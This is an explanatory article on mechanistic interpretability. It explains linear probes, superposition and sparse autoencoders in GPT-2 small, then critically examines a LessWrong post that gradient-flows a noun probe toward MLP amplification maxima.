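# Gradient-flowing a linear probe to find out what it detects

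## What is a linear probe, and why is it hard to say what one detects?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal numbers to predict a property of the network's input, such as whether a word is a noun. Probing is a method in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Probes take little compute to train and usually predict the property well. If a probe can pick out nouns, the network's internal numbers hold enough information to tell nouns from other words. But the probe's success doesn't show which part of those numbers it responds to, or whether the network itself uses that part.

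*In search of natural features*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed narrowing down what a probe detects by moving it in small steps towards directions that the network amplifies and seeing where it stops. The post tried this on a noun probe in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The explanations below use the same probe as their example.

### Activations and directions

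GPT-2 small predicts the next token in a text from the ones before it. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word but sometimes a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. According to the tutorial *Building GPT-2 from scratch mechanistic interpretability view*, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and each token enters the network as a vector (a list) of 768 numbers, which then passes through 12 layers.

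Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every part takes its input from a running total and adds its output back in. For the MLP this amounts to

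x_after = x_before + MLP(x_before).

The residual stream at any depth in the model is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers up to that point have added.

An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one token, such as the 768 numbers going into the layer-6 MLP for "house" in "the old house". A direction is a vector of length one in the same 768-dimensional space. The component of an activation x along a direction v is how much of x lies along v. It equals the dot product v·x, which is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a component of 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), 3 along (1, 0), and 0 along (0.8, −0.6).

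Nothing in the architecture makes one direction of the residual stream more important than another. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. If some directions matter more, that must come from what training did to the layers, or from the text.

### Training a noun probe

Training a noun probe requires text with the nouns already marked. Course slides by Riemenschneider (2024) show a typical set-up for *GPT-2 small*. The data are the first 1,000 sentences of the English Web Treebank (a collection of web text with grammatical labels), or 25,533 words. The set-up holds back a fifth of the words for testing and fits a logistic regression for each layer. The slides use grammatical subjects as the label, and a noun probe would need only a different label.

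Logistic regression looks for 768 weights w and a single offset b such that

p = σ(w·x + b)

comes out close to 1 when x belongs to a noun and close to 0 when it does not. Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing w by its own length gives the probe's direction. The offset sets how large the component along that direction must be before the probe's answer switches to "noun".

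Many probes, including the one in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), first standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights then apply to the rescaled activations, so one has to divide each weight by the matching standard deviation to get the direction that training found in the original space. Without this step, one gets a different vector.

Accuracy on the held-back words is the obvious score, but it flatters a probe when the label is uncommon. Suppose 250 of 1,000 test tokens are nouns. A classifier that never answers "noun" is 75% accurate. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use the F1 score instead, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that really are nouns) with recall (the share of nouns that the probe flags):

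F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A probe that flags 260 tokens, 230 of them nouns, has a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.90. The classifier that never predicts "noun" has a recall of 0, so its F1 is 0.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

"Feature" is a much looser word than "probe". Gurnee and colleagues say that the field has no agreed definition, and use the word for any property of the input that most people would recognise. By that definition, "noun" is a feature whatever the network does, so it is too broad for the question about the noun probe. Here we need a stricter sense, in which a feature is a property that the network itself represents and uses. We would need evidence from the network to tell whether "noun" is a feature in this sense.

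Researchers commonly assume that each such feature has its own direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For example, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, splits the assumption into three: that a feature is a single number, that a dot product with some direction approximately recovers that number, and that the whole activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Bushnaq objects that people treat the third as following from the first two, which it doesn't. A working noun probe is evidence that a dot product approximately recovers the label, but not that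 the activation is a sum with "noun" as one of the terms.

If activations do break up that way, at most 768 features can have mutually perpendicular directions in a 768-dimensional space, and a language model could plausibly use many more. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small artificial networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. Interference does little harm if each feature is absent most of the time, because overlapping features then rarely occur together and the network's nonlinearities can filter out small false readings.

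Because of superposition, a probe's direction can differ from a feature's direction even when the probe recovers that feature perfectly. Suppose GPT-2 small has a noun direction n and a direction d for "the previous token was a determiner" (a word such as "the", "a" or "my"), with n·d = 0.3. An activation a·n + c·d, where a and c are the strengths of the two features, has a component of a + 0.3c along n, so a preceding determiner inflates the noun reading. A good probe corrects for this by subtracting some of d. The vector n − 0.3d has a dot product of zero with d and therefore responds only to a, but it points about 17 degrees away from n. With hundreds of overlapping features, the difference could be much larger.

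Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to find the overlapping directions without any labels. An SAE is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Each dᵢ is the direction of one dictionary entry, or latent, and b is a constant vector. The coefficient fᵢ is how active that latent is, and is never negative. Training penalises both the squared error of the rebuilt activation and the sum of the fᵢ, and the second penalty drives most of the fᵢ to zero. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes a widely available set of these autoencoders, with about 25,000 latents per layer. At layer 6, roughly 50 latents are active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations account for 93.9% of the variance in the originals.

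People then name a latent by looking at the tokens on which it is most active. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because the SAE learns from activations on a body of text and can pick up patterns in the text that the network does not treat as units. *In search of natural features* repeats a thought experiment in which a network handles elephants purely as a combination of "gray", "animal" and "large", but an SAE trained on enough elephant examples could still learn a separate latent for them.

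GPT-2's dictionaries contain no obvious noun latent. If they did, comparing the probe with it could give at least a first answer about what the probe detects. The post treats this lack as an unsolved puzzle, and it is part of the reason for trying another approach.

Researchers can use directions to change a network's behaviour as well as to measure its activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network is running and observe how the output changes. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known case, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the latent's activation, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

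### Three claims about one probe

Suppose the noun probe scores well. It is tempting to announce that GPT-2 small has a noun feature and that the probe has found it. That announcement runs together three claims:

- **Prediction.** The component along the probe's direction predicts whether a token is a noun.
- **Representation.** The network represents being a noun along that direction.
- **Use.** Later computation in the network depends on that direction.

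A probe's test score measures only how well the probe predicts. Researchers still routinely infer from a high score that the model represents the feature. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* describes linear decodability as the standard testable form of the claim that a model has encoded a feature.

The determiner direction shows how the step can go wrong. In English, a noun often follows a determiner, either directly or after an adjective. Attention copies information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation for "house" in "the house" can easily contain a component that records only that the previous token was a determiner. Suppose the probe detects that component. If 110 of 1,000 test tokens follow a determiner and 80 of those are nouns, the probe is right about 73% of the tokens it flags, while only 25% of all tokens are nouns. It is still a mediocre probe on its own, because it misses two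 thirds of the nouns. But logistic regression can also use other clues, such as endings like "-tion" or the identity of particular common words. The combined probe might reach a high F1 even if the network has no single quantity that represents "noun".

The determiner direction predicts nouns to some extent, but it doesn't represent them. The component along it is large on "old" in "the old house", which is an adjective, and small on "Dogs" in "Dogs bark", which is a noun. The network may not use the direction either. Elhage and colleagues observe that information stays in the residual stream until some layer removes it, so the trace of the determiner could be a leftover that no later layer reads. Or later layers may well read it to help predict the next token, in which case the network uses the direction, but as information about determiners rather than nouns.

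Philosophers make much the same distinction between carrying information and representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although the tree does not represent its age to anything. Harding's criteria for representation in language models, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require that the system use the information for its task and that the activation be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. The second requirement is contentious, and that paper drops it, but it fits the noun case well. When the determiner component is large on "old", it correctly indicates the determiner, and the mistake about nouns comes from the experimenter's label rather than from the network.

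Test data with many adjectives after determiners and many nouns without them would expose the flaw in this particular probe. Gurnee and colleagues discuss the same problem with a probe for politicians. If the non-politician examples are random tokens, the probe cannot separate "politician" from "person", and if they are all names of other people, it cannot separate "politician" from "political". Each choice of contrasting examples rules out some rival properties but not others, and nobody has a complete list of rivals.

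A better score doesn't show what a probe detects either. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that even a random nonlinear map with enough dimensions allows a linear readout of almost any reasonably smooth property. Training a network does make concepts easier to read, but it makes nearly all of them easy to read. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the median probe on a trained model was about 99.8% accurate, so the score does little to distinguish the concepts that matter to the network. A good score also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak overlap between the SAE latents that a truth probe weighted most and the ones that most affected the model's answers.

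Even when a noun probe works, we don't know which of the network's own features it reads. It could be reading a noun feature, a neighbouring one such as the determiner feature, a blend of several, or nothing that the network treats as a unit. Intervening on the network is one way to find out. *In search of natural features* proposes starting from the probe's direction and moving it uphill on a score of how the layer treats each direction, on the theory that the direction where it stops reflects the network more than the labels used to train the probe.

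## Which score does the probe climb, and how?

Moving a vector uphill requires a score that gives every direction a number. The probe's own output doesn't work as this score. For an activation x, the output is w·x + b, and its gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest) is w at every x. Among vectors of length one, the one with the largest dot product with w is w itself, scaled to length one. So a flow that climbs the probe's output ends at the probe's own direction, and a flow that starts there never moves. Using σ to turn the output into a probability doesn't change this, because σ rises whenever its input does.

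The score therefore has to come from the network. The LessWrong post uses an amplification score, which measures how much more an MLP layer amplifies a direction when the signal along it is large than when it is small. The idea comes from research on error correction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) starts from the theory that a network computing with overlapping features has to suppress interference while preserving the features, so it should respond differently to feature directions than to others.

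### How much a layer amplifies a direction

Let F(x) = x + MLP(x) stand for the whole MLP step, including the running total that the MLP adds to. Take the activation x for one token, add a tiny amount ε of a direction v, and run the layer on both versions. The layer's gain along v at that token is the change that comes out along v, divided by the change that went in:

gain = (v·F(x + εv) − v·F(x)) / ε

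At a gain of 1, small changes along v keep their size. At 1.3 they grow by 30%, and at 0.8 they shrink by 20%.

As ε shrinks towards zero, the gain approaches vᵀJ(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian of F at x, a 768 × 768 table of rates of change. The entry in row i and column j is how fast output i changes with input j. Multiplying J(x) by v gives the rate at which the whole output changes as x moves along v, and the dot product with v (written vᵀ) keeps only the part of that change along v.

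The gain differs from token to token because the MLP is nonlinear. Its average over many tokens would be a poor score to climb. That average is a quadratic form, vᵀMv, where M is the average Jacobian. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out, about their own measure of sensitivity, that a quadratic form cannot favour more directions than the space has dimensions, whereas superposition needs many more. The restriction is much worse for a flow because, leaving ties aside, a quadratic form on the unit sphere has only two maxima, a direction and its opposite, so a noun probe, a verb probe and a random vector would all end up on the same line.

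A method called MELBO climbs another score. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe it, MELBO looks for the unit-length direction that, when added to an activation, changes the activations at a later layer the most. It needs no labels either, and the LessWrong post notes the similarity. But MELBO counts a large downstream change in any direction, while the amplification score counts only what comes out along v and then compares two groups of tokens.

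### Comparing large signals with small ones

The post's model for this comparison is the noise gate, a sound-engineering device that lets loud sound through and mutes quiet hiss. A network could use the same operation to clean up interference. *A tale of three theories* (Vaintrob, 2026) trains a small network to do this. The network receives a list of zeros with two or three ones, plus random noise, and has to return the list without the noise. Its nonlinearity, tanh³, pushes small inputs toward zero. It maps 0.2 to about 0.008 and 2 to about 0.90, so a tenfold difference between signal and noise becomes more than a hundredfold.

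To measure how far a layer acts as a noise gate along v, split the tokens into those with a large component along v and the rest, and subtract one average gain from the other:

A(v) = E[vᵀJ(x)v | v·x > t] − E[vᵀJ(x)v | v·x ≤ t]

E is an average over activations from a sample of text, the vertical bar means "given that", and t is the threshold between large and small. This formula is reconstructed from the post's description in words, so the code behind the experiments could differ in details such as how it sets t.

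If the average gain is 1.3 above the threshold and 0.9 below it, the score is 0.4. Gains of 0.9 and 0.5 also give 0.4, although the layer then shrinks both groups. A high score means the layer widens the gap between large and small components, which it can do by boosting the large ones or damping the small ones.

A linear layer scores zero along every direction because its Jacobian is the same for all tokens, which makes the two averages equal. This is true even if the layer multiplies everything along v by a hundred. The residual connection also cancels. The Jacobian of F is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the MLP, and the identity adds exactly 1 to every token's gain, so only the MLP's nonlinearity can make the score nonzero.

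The neurons inside the MLP show where a positive score can come from. In the simplest kind, a neuron reads the activation along one direction a and writes along another direction c. Its contribution to the gain along v is

(v·a)(v·c)s(x),

where s(x) is the slope of the neuron's activation function at that token, roughly 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sort neurons by comparing what they read with what they write. An enrichment neuron writes roughly the direction it reads, adding more of whatever it detects, and a depletion neuron writes the opposite. An enrichment neuron for v is on mainly when v·x is large, so it raises the first average more than the second. A depletion neuron for v lowers the score.

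In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, enrichment neurons were more common in the early-middle layers, and later layers tended towards depletion. GPT-2 small was not among the 12, and the neurons in those models are more complicated because each reads two directions at once. Still, the pattern makes it plausible that layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the middle layer used in most of the post's experiments, has some directions with clearly positive scores.

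If the threshold t is 0, replacing v by −v swaps the two groups of tokens and leaves every gain unchanged, so A(−v) = −A(v), and a direction and its opposite cannot both score highly. The post's two reported maxima point in almost exactly opposite directions, so if the reconstructed formula is right, the post's threshold was not zero.

The post also uses a modified GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, the step in the standard model that rescales each activation by its own standard deviation before it enters the attention part or the MLP. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes how fine-tuning (a further round of training) can remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 models of every size. According to the same page, researchers otherwise often freeze the standard deviation when they analyse a model, which is an imperfect approximation. LayerNorm would distort the amplification score because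 it is nonlinear. Doubling an activation leaves its rescaled version unchanged, so the MLP's contribution to the gain halves. Even a linear MLP would then get a nonzero score, because tokens with a large component along v tend to have longer activations.

### What whitening changes

Residual-stream activations vary much more along some directions than along others. A threshold that half the tokens pass along one direction might be out of reach along another. The post's main set-up therefore whitens the activations first:

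z = C^(−1/2)(x − m)

Here m is the mean activation and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary along each direction and which components vary together. After whitening, the variance is 1 along every direction, so a given t is equally strict in every direction, at least for bell-shaped data. The residual connection still cancels, because the same rescaling applies before and after the layer. The post calls whitening a technicality and reports that most of its results hold without it.

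For a probe, however, whitening can change where the flow starts. Suppose two-dimensional activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and a probe has weights (0.6, 0.8). To produce the same outputs on whitened data, the probe needs weights of (6, 0.8), which point about 8 degrees from the first axis. But one could also treat the probe as a displacement, a vector added to activations, as in steering. Whitening then divides its components by the standard deviations, giving (0.06, 0.8), which points about 4 degrees from the second axis. The two starting points are 78 degrees apart.

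The first conversion is the right one for a probe, because a probe reads activations. It also helps us choose whether to flow the probe or the difference between the two classes' mean activations. A good probe's direction can differ from the feature's own, as in the determiner example, but *StefanHex's Shortform* notes that the difference of means does give the feature's direction when features are uncorrelated. If nouns and other tokens form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, the ideal probe is proportional to C⁻¹ times the difference of means. Whitening the probe as a reader and the difference of means as a displacement then gives the same direction, so we can start from either. Real activations only roughly fit that assumption, and the post doesn't specify which conversion its noun experiment used.

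### The flow, step by step

Given a score, the flow is ordinary gradient ascent on the unit sphere. A standard version goes as follows:

1. Divide the probe's weights by their length to get a direction v (in whitened space, if the method uses whitening).
2. Compute v·x and the gain along v for each token in the sample, and from them A(v).
3. Compute the gradient g, the direction in which A rises fastest.
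4. Subtract the part of g that lies along v, leaving g − (g·v)v.
5. Add a small multiple η of the result to v.
6. Divide the new vector by its length, and go back to step 2.

The part of g along v would only change v's length, and only its direction matters. *Global rates of convergence for nonconvex optimization on manifolds* (2016) uses the sphere as an example of its general method. The gradient on the sphere is the ordinary gradient projected onto the tangent space (the vectors at right angles to v), and dividing the updated vector by its length returns it to the sphere.

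One could skip step 4 and let step 6 correct the length. With small steps, this shortcut still turns v in the right direction, but the component of g along v changes the effective step size from η to η/(1 + η g·v). *Keep your distance* (2025), a paper on spreading points over a sphere, found in its experiments that the shortcut behaved worse than the projected version.

Step 3 is more complicated than it looks, because turning v changes the score in two ways. It changes every token's gain, and it moves some tokens across the threshold. In a finite sample, a small enough turn usually moves no token across, so software that computes gradients automatically picks up only the first effect. The flow may then stop slightly to one side of the true maximum. A gradual threshold, with tokens near t counting partly towards each group, would capture both effects.

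How long to run the flow is a separate choice. A full flow continues until no small turn raises the score, so it ends at an amplification maximum. A short flow stops after a limited number of steps, while v still depends heavily on where it began. The post reports only four maxima in its main set-up, so the end point of a full flow there can carry at most two bits of information about the probe. A short flow keeps more information about the probe, but its result depends on the step size and the number of steps, neither of which has an obviously correct value. In experiments the post describes as rough, a short flow often moved probes and activations strongly towards their most active feature.

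In a full flow, the gradient vanishes at saddle points, where the score rises in some directions and falls in others, as well as at maxima. It is therefore worth nudging v and restarting the flow to see whether v returns to the same point. Stopping a flow too soon can also make one maximum look like several. The post reports more end points when the ascent ran for less time or with added friction.

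### A layer with one gate

A layer with a single gate is simple enough to work out by hand. Let the gate lie along a direction u:

MLP(x) = ReLU(u·x) u

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero (GPT-2 uses a smoothed version). If the component of x along u is positive, the layer adds a second copy of it. Otherwise, it adds nothing. We assume that the activations follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, as whitening would roughly produce, and that the threshold t is 0.

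For a direction v at an angle φ to u, the gain along v is 1 + cos²φ when the gate is open and 1 when it is closed. The factor cos φ appears twice because only that fraction of an input change along v lies along u, and only that fraction of the gate's output lies along v.

How often is the gate open in each group of tokens? If φ = 0, it is open for every token with v·x > 0 and for none of the rest. In general, with φ in radians, the gate is open for a fraction 1 − φ/π of the tokens above the threshold and φ/π of those below it. The two half-planes u·x > 0 and v·x > 0 overlap in an angle of π − φ out of π, and the activations point equally often in every direction. Subtracting one average gain from the other gives

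A(v) = cos²φ (1 − 2φ/π).

The score is 1 when v lies along the gate, 0.5 at 30 degrees from it, 0.08 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. It is negative beyond 90 degrees and reaches −1 at −u.

A probe that starts 60 degrees from the gate therefore has an uphill path all the way to it. With η = 0.2 and the exact slope of this formula, the first six steps are:

| Step | Angle to the gate | Amplification score |
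|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0° | 0.08 |
| 1 | 54.9° | 0.13 |
| 2 | 48.3° | 0.21 |
| 3 | 39.8° | 0.33 |
| 4 | 29.4° | 0.51 |
| 5 | 17.4° | 0.73 |
| 6 | 5.7° | 0.93 |

The seventh step overshoots and lands 3.6 degrees past the gate. In this idealised layer the score has a sharp peak at u, so the slope stays steep up to the maximum and the flow can settle there only by taking smaller and smaller steps. A flow of two steps would have stopped at 48 degrees, still much closer to the original probe than to the gate.

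The climb can also start slowly, because in 768 dimensions a random direction is typically about 2 degrees from perpendicular to any given gate, where the score is around 0.00003 and almost flat. A probe that starts more than 90 degrees from u turns towards it but stalls at 90 degrees, where the gradient vanishes. In a real layer, other neurons would probably determine where such a probe went next.

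### A layer with two gates

With a second gate of the same strength, perpendicular to the first, the flow has a choice of end points. For a probe in the plane of the two gates, at an angle φ to the first, the scores from the two gates add up:

A(v) = cos²φ (1 − 2φ/π) + sin²φ (2φ/π)

The total is 1 at either gate and falls to 0.5 halfway between them, at 45 degrees. This is the border between the two basins (the sets of starting directions that lead to each maximum). Probes at 40 and 50 degrees from the first gate both score 0.51, but the one at 40 degrees rises towards the first gate and the one at 50 degrees rises towards the second. Although they start only 10 degrees apart, a full flow takes them to perpendicular directions.

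If one gate is stronger, the border moves toward the weaker one. For example, if the second gate adds three times as much as the first for the same input, the border lies only about 26 degrees from the first gate. A probe that starts 30 degrees from the first gate and 60 degrees from the second then flows to the second, even though the first is closer.

In these examples each gate writes the same direction it reads, but real neurons often write a different one. For example, a neuron might read a determiner direction d and write a perpendicular noun direction n, because a noun is likely to follow. This neuron could be very useful for predicting text, but it adds nothing to the score of d or of n, since a signal along either one produces no extra output along the same direction. It does add to the score of a blend of the two. Under the same assumptions as before, the score has a maximum of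 about 0.29 at 32 degrees from d toward n. A flow could settle at this blend, which is neither the direction the neuron reads nor the one it writes.

The post acknowledges that it treats a direction as the same channel before and after the layer. It reports that more sophisticated versions, which let the channel shift between layers, changed the behaviour little or not at all. This is some reassurance about GPT-2 small, but it doesn't rule out blends of this kind.

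These calculations did not use the labels the probe was trained on. Once training has fixed w, the flow depends only on the layer's weights, a sample of ordinary text and the threshold. If a noun probe and a past-tense verb probe both started 40 degrees from the first gate, in the plane of two equal gates, they would end at the same direction.

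## What happened when a noun probe was flowed?

The noun probe ended at a direction labelled "abstract nouns". How much that tells us depends on where else it could have ended. The LessWrong post is mostly about those possible end points and has only a few sentences on the probe.

The post appeared in the summer of 2026, after 23 June, when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim submitted the paper that inspired it. Dmitry Vaintrob almost certainly wrote it, because it mentions the author's joint work on computation in superposition with Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel and Lawrence Chan, and he is the only other author of that work. The author did the project for fun in about a week, relying on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The author calls the results preliminary, asks readers to look for bugs, and has made the code public. The noun-probe experiment apparently used the layer-6 MLP, as most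 of the others did.

### Four maxima

Random directions have an amplification score of zero because the author subtracts their typical score from every score. Activations from ordinary text, treated as directions, score higher, and SAE latents score higher still. Broad latents from a coarse dictionary averaged 0.140, while the narrower latents that subdivide them averaged 0.104.

The author found that SAE latents are not even approximately maxima, although these numbers might suggest that they sit at or near the maxima. A flow that starts at a latent keeps climbing and moves away from it.

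In the main set-up, every full flow from the activations for more than 100,000 tokens reached one of the same four directions. If those tokens were independent draws, a fifth maximum that attracted one activation in 30,000 would very likely have turned up. But the author claims only to have found the maxima that flows reach from ordinary text. A probe's direction isn't an activation, so its flow could in principle start somewhere no activation does and reach a different maximum, but the noun probe ended at one of the four.

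Four maxima is surprisingly few for a complicated score on a 768-dimensional sphere. The author suggests that the small model or the hard threshold in the score might be responsible, and gives a theoretical reason to expect few maxima. Cleaning up the signal along one more direction takes at least about one bit of information in the network's weights, so a layer can't do it for many more directions than it has weights. The layer-6 MLP has about 4.7 million weights, so this argument makes an astronomical number of maxima unlikely but doesn't explain why there are four rather than four thousand.

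To label the maxima, the author looked at the tokens with the largest components along each direction and at the text GPT-2 produced when steered with it. Two were easy to label. One goes with the word "the" and the other with whitespace. The third, "word continuation", has its largest components on apostrophes and tokens in the middle of words. Steering with it produced invented names, slang and a lot of swearing, and about half of 24 continuations had a negative tone.

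The author calls the fourth direction, for abstract nouns, quite unambiguous, both in the tokens that activate it and in the text it produces. The steered examples in the post are mostly made-up quotations from news stories, with a somewhat positive tone. In an earlier version of the experiment, the top tokens for a neighbouring direction included God, Buddhism, democracy, bicycles and bananas. Bicycles and bananas aren't abstract in the usual sense. Elsewhere the author says the direction responds particularly to nouns for types or kinds of thing, which fits these examples better.

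The post also gives most of the angles between the four directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is their dot product. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Pair of maxima | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract nouns and "the" | close to −1 | almost opposite |
| Abstract nouns and word continuation | 0.28 | 74° |
| Abstract nouns and whitespace | −0.28 | 106° |
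| Whitespace and word continuation | 0.26 | 75° |
| Whitespace and "the" | 0.06 | 87° |

Cosines of 0.26 or 0.28 are well above the typical value for two random directions in 768 dimensions, which is about 0.04 in magnitude, so these maxima are far from independent of one another.

The other angles also limit how close "the" and abstract nouns can be to exact opposites. Whitespace is 106 degrees from abstract nouns, and so 74 degrees from their exact opposite, but it is 87 degrees from "the". The "the" direction must therefore be at least 13 degrees from that opposite. The two directions are still close enough to opposite that a token with a large component along one will nearly always have a strongly negative component along the other.

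### What the noun probe did

The author trained a noun probe and ran a full flow from it, which ended at the abstract-noun maximum. The author calls this outcome confident but gives no number to support that, and refers to the appendix for another setting in which the probe behaved differently. The appendix describes an earlier version of the experiment, which had around 100 maxima, but its text doesn't return to the noun probe. The probe presumably ended at one of those other maxima, but we don't know which one or how far it was from the abstract-noun direction. The author then declares the noun feature found and asks, without answering, whether it is really a noun feature.

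The post gives only one reason to think that flowing a probe is sensible, which is that short flows "often – though not always" moved probes and activations towards their top-activating feature. It doesn't define "top-activating feature" or give a success rate. The term probably means an SAE latent. For an activation, this would be the latent that is most active on it. For a probe, it might be the latent whose direction is most similar to the probe's, or the one that is most active when the SAE receives the probe's vector as input, and these could be different latents.

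If that reading is right, the remark is about a different procedure from the one used on the noun probe. A short flow might bring a vector closer to a latent, but a full flow continues past it, since latents aren't maxima. We could therefore infer little about full flows from the success of short ones. It would be more useful to know which latent the noun probe approached during its flow, particularly because the dictionaries have no obvious noun latent.

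The author also doesn't report what text the probe was trained on, how accurately it predicted nouns, or which words counted as nouns, all of which would help in judging the result. Whether proper names counted could matter. In the earlier version of the experiment, the top tokens for a neighbour of the word-continuation direction were the first pieces of surnames, mostly on male names. A probe trained to count "Johnson" as a noun might start closer to that maximum than one trained only on common nouns.

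We also don't know how far the flow moved the probe. A starting cosine of 0.8 with the abstract-noun direction would mean the flow made a modest correction, while a cosine of 0.05 would mean nearly everything about the end point came from the flow. It would also help to know the amplification score before and after the flow, and the probe's accuracy on nouns at the maximum, which would be easy to measure on the original test words.

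The post mentions only one noun probe and no controls. Flowing several noun probes trained on different samples of text would show whether they all reach the same maximum. Flowing a verb probe, a probe trained on shuffled labels and a set of random vectors would show whether other starting points reach it too. Even knowing what share of the 100,000 activations went to each maximum would help. If 70% of them ended at abstract nouns, it would be less surprising that the noun probe did too.

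### Do the maxima survive changes to the set-up?

The number of maxima depends a good deal on the method. There were around 100, rather than four, in an earlier version where the author let each direction rotate slightly between the layer's input and output in response to the data. This seems to conflict with the post's remark that letting the channel shift barely changes the behaviour. The two remarks may refer to different treatments, or the author may mean only that the main directions keep close neighbours. But the difference is large for anyone who wants to know where a particular probe will end up.

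The text used to compute the score also matters. To test how much, the author kept GPT-2's weights but replaced ordinary text with bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The bigram statistics come from GPT-2's own predictions after a single token, so neighbouring tokens form plausible pairs, but the text has no meaning beyond that.

Three of the four maxima survived almost unchanged. The abstract-noun maximum disappeared, and a direction for fragments in the middle of words took its place. Two new directions related to spaces also appeared. The author finds the result promising because most of the maxima came back even without longer context, and because abstract nouns are what one would expect to lose first. The author suspects that the abstract-noun maximum would return if the text were short passages written by GPT-2 itself, but didn't test this.

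This result is less encouraging for the noun probe. On bigram text, a full flow from the same probe in the same network would have had to end somewhere else. Bigram text still contains plenty of nouns, and GPT-2 could recognise many of them from the word alone and others from a determiner just before them. We might therefore expect the maximum to survive if it reflected being a noun in general, whereas it would be more likely to vanish if its direction depended on a noun's role in a longer passage. But GPT-2 wasn't trained on text like this, and its middle layers may handle it in unusual ways, so the test can't show which description is right.

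The author also reversed the sign of the score to look for the directions that the layer damps most when the signal is large. At the same threshold, this gave two more directions, which Claude labelled "mid-word fragments" and "function words" (words such as "of" and "and"). Both survived the change to bigram text, but the author hadn't yet explored them. With a different threshold, the layer also damps most of the simple directions it amplifies. The author's explanation is that a layer may boost a signal to separate it from noise but also stop it from growing too large. The choice of threshold therefore matters, because the same direction can be a maximum at one threshold and a minimum at another.

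Across other layers and models, the author found between three and six reachable maxima. The post shows broadly similar sets of maxima for three layers of GPT-2. Meta's Llama, which splits text into tokens differently and uses another kind of nonlinearity, also had only a few maxima, of comparable types. New kinds occasionally appeared. This is decent evidence that having only a few maxima isn't specific to one layer. It doesn't replicate the noun result, because the author doesn't report flowing a noun probe in any of these cases.

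When the author used other methods to produce larger sets of directions, the next easily interpreted ones were associated with particular parts of speech, such as prepositions, pronouns and numerals. One direction seemed to switch off most of the layer when little was happening. The author currently guesses that the maxima mostly aren't features in the usual sense, and that their effects on text are side effects of some computation in the layer. The abstract-noun direction is the one possible exception, because it was associated with nouns fairly consistently.

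### Could this be principal component analysis in disguise?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. It doesn't account for what the next layer does with those activations. If the maxima were little more than the top few principal components, the flow would only show where GPT-2's activations vary, and the noise-gate theory would add nothing. The author thinks this is the most likely way the results could turn out to be uninteresting.

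The evidence for this worry comes from six directions: the four maxima and the two that the layer damps. A single three-dimensional subspace accounts for 0.976 of their norm. The subspace spanned by the top three principal components accounts for 0.838.

Both figures are high. If "norm" here means squared length, the best three-dimensional subspace for six unrelated, nearly perpendicular directions would capture only about half of it, or about two thirds if two of them were almost opposite, as "the" and abstract nouns are here. PCA picks the top three principal components without using the six directions, yet they capture 86% as much as the best three-dimensional subspace does. They would capture only about 0.4% of the squared length of random directions.

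Some of that overlap could come from whitening. Whitened data have no top principal components, so the comparison presumably takes place in the original activation space. Converting a whitened direction back as a displacement multiplies its components by the standard deviations that whitening divided out. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the whitened direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (6, 0.8), which has 98% of its squared length along the first principal component. Almost any other starting direction would also point mostly that way after conversion. The post doesn't specify how the author converted the direction. Putting random whitened directions through the same steps would show how much of the 0.838 the conversion accounts for.

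The author gives two replies to the PCA explanation. First, PCA doesn't obviously explain why six directions should lie almost entirely in three dimensions. Second, the maxima found in different layers and models match one another better than the principal components do. The second reply is stronger, because it's hard to see why the maxima would match better if they were only a noisy version of PCA. It would be more convincing if the author reported the size of the difference and included a comparison against random directions.

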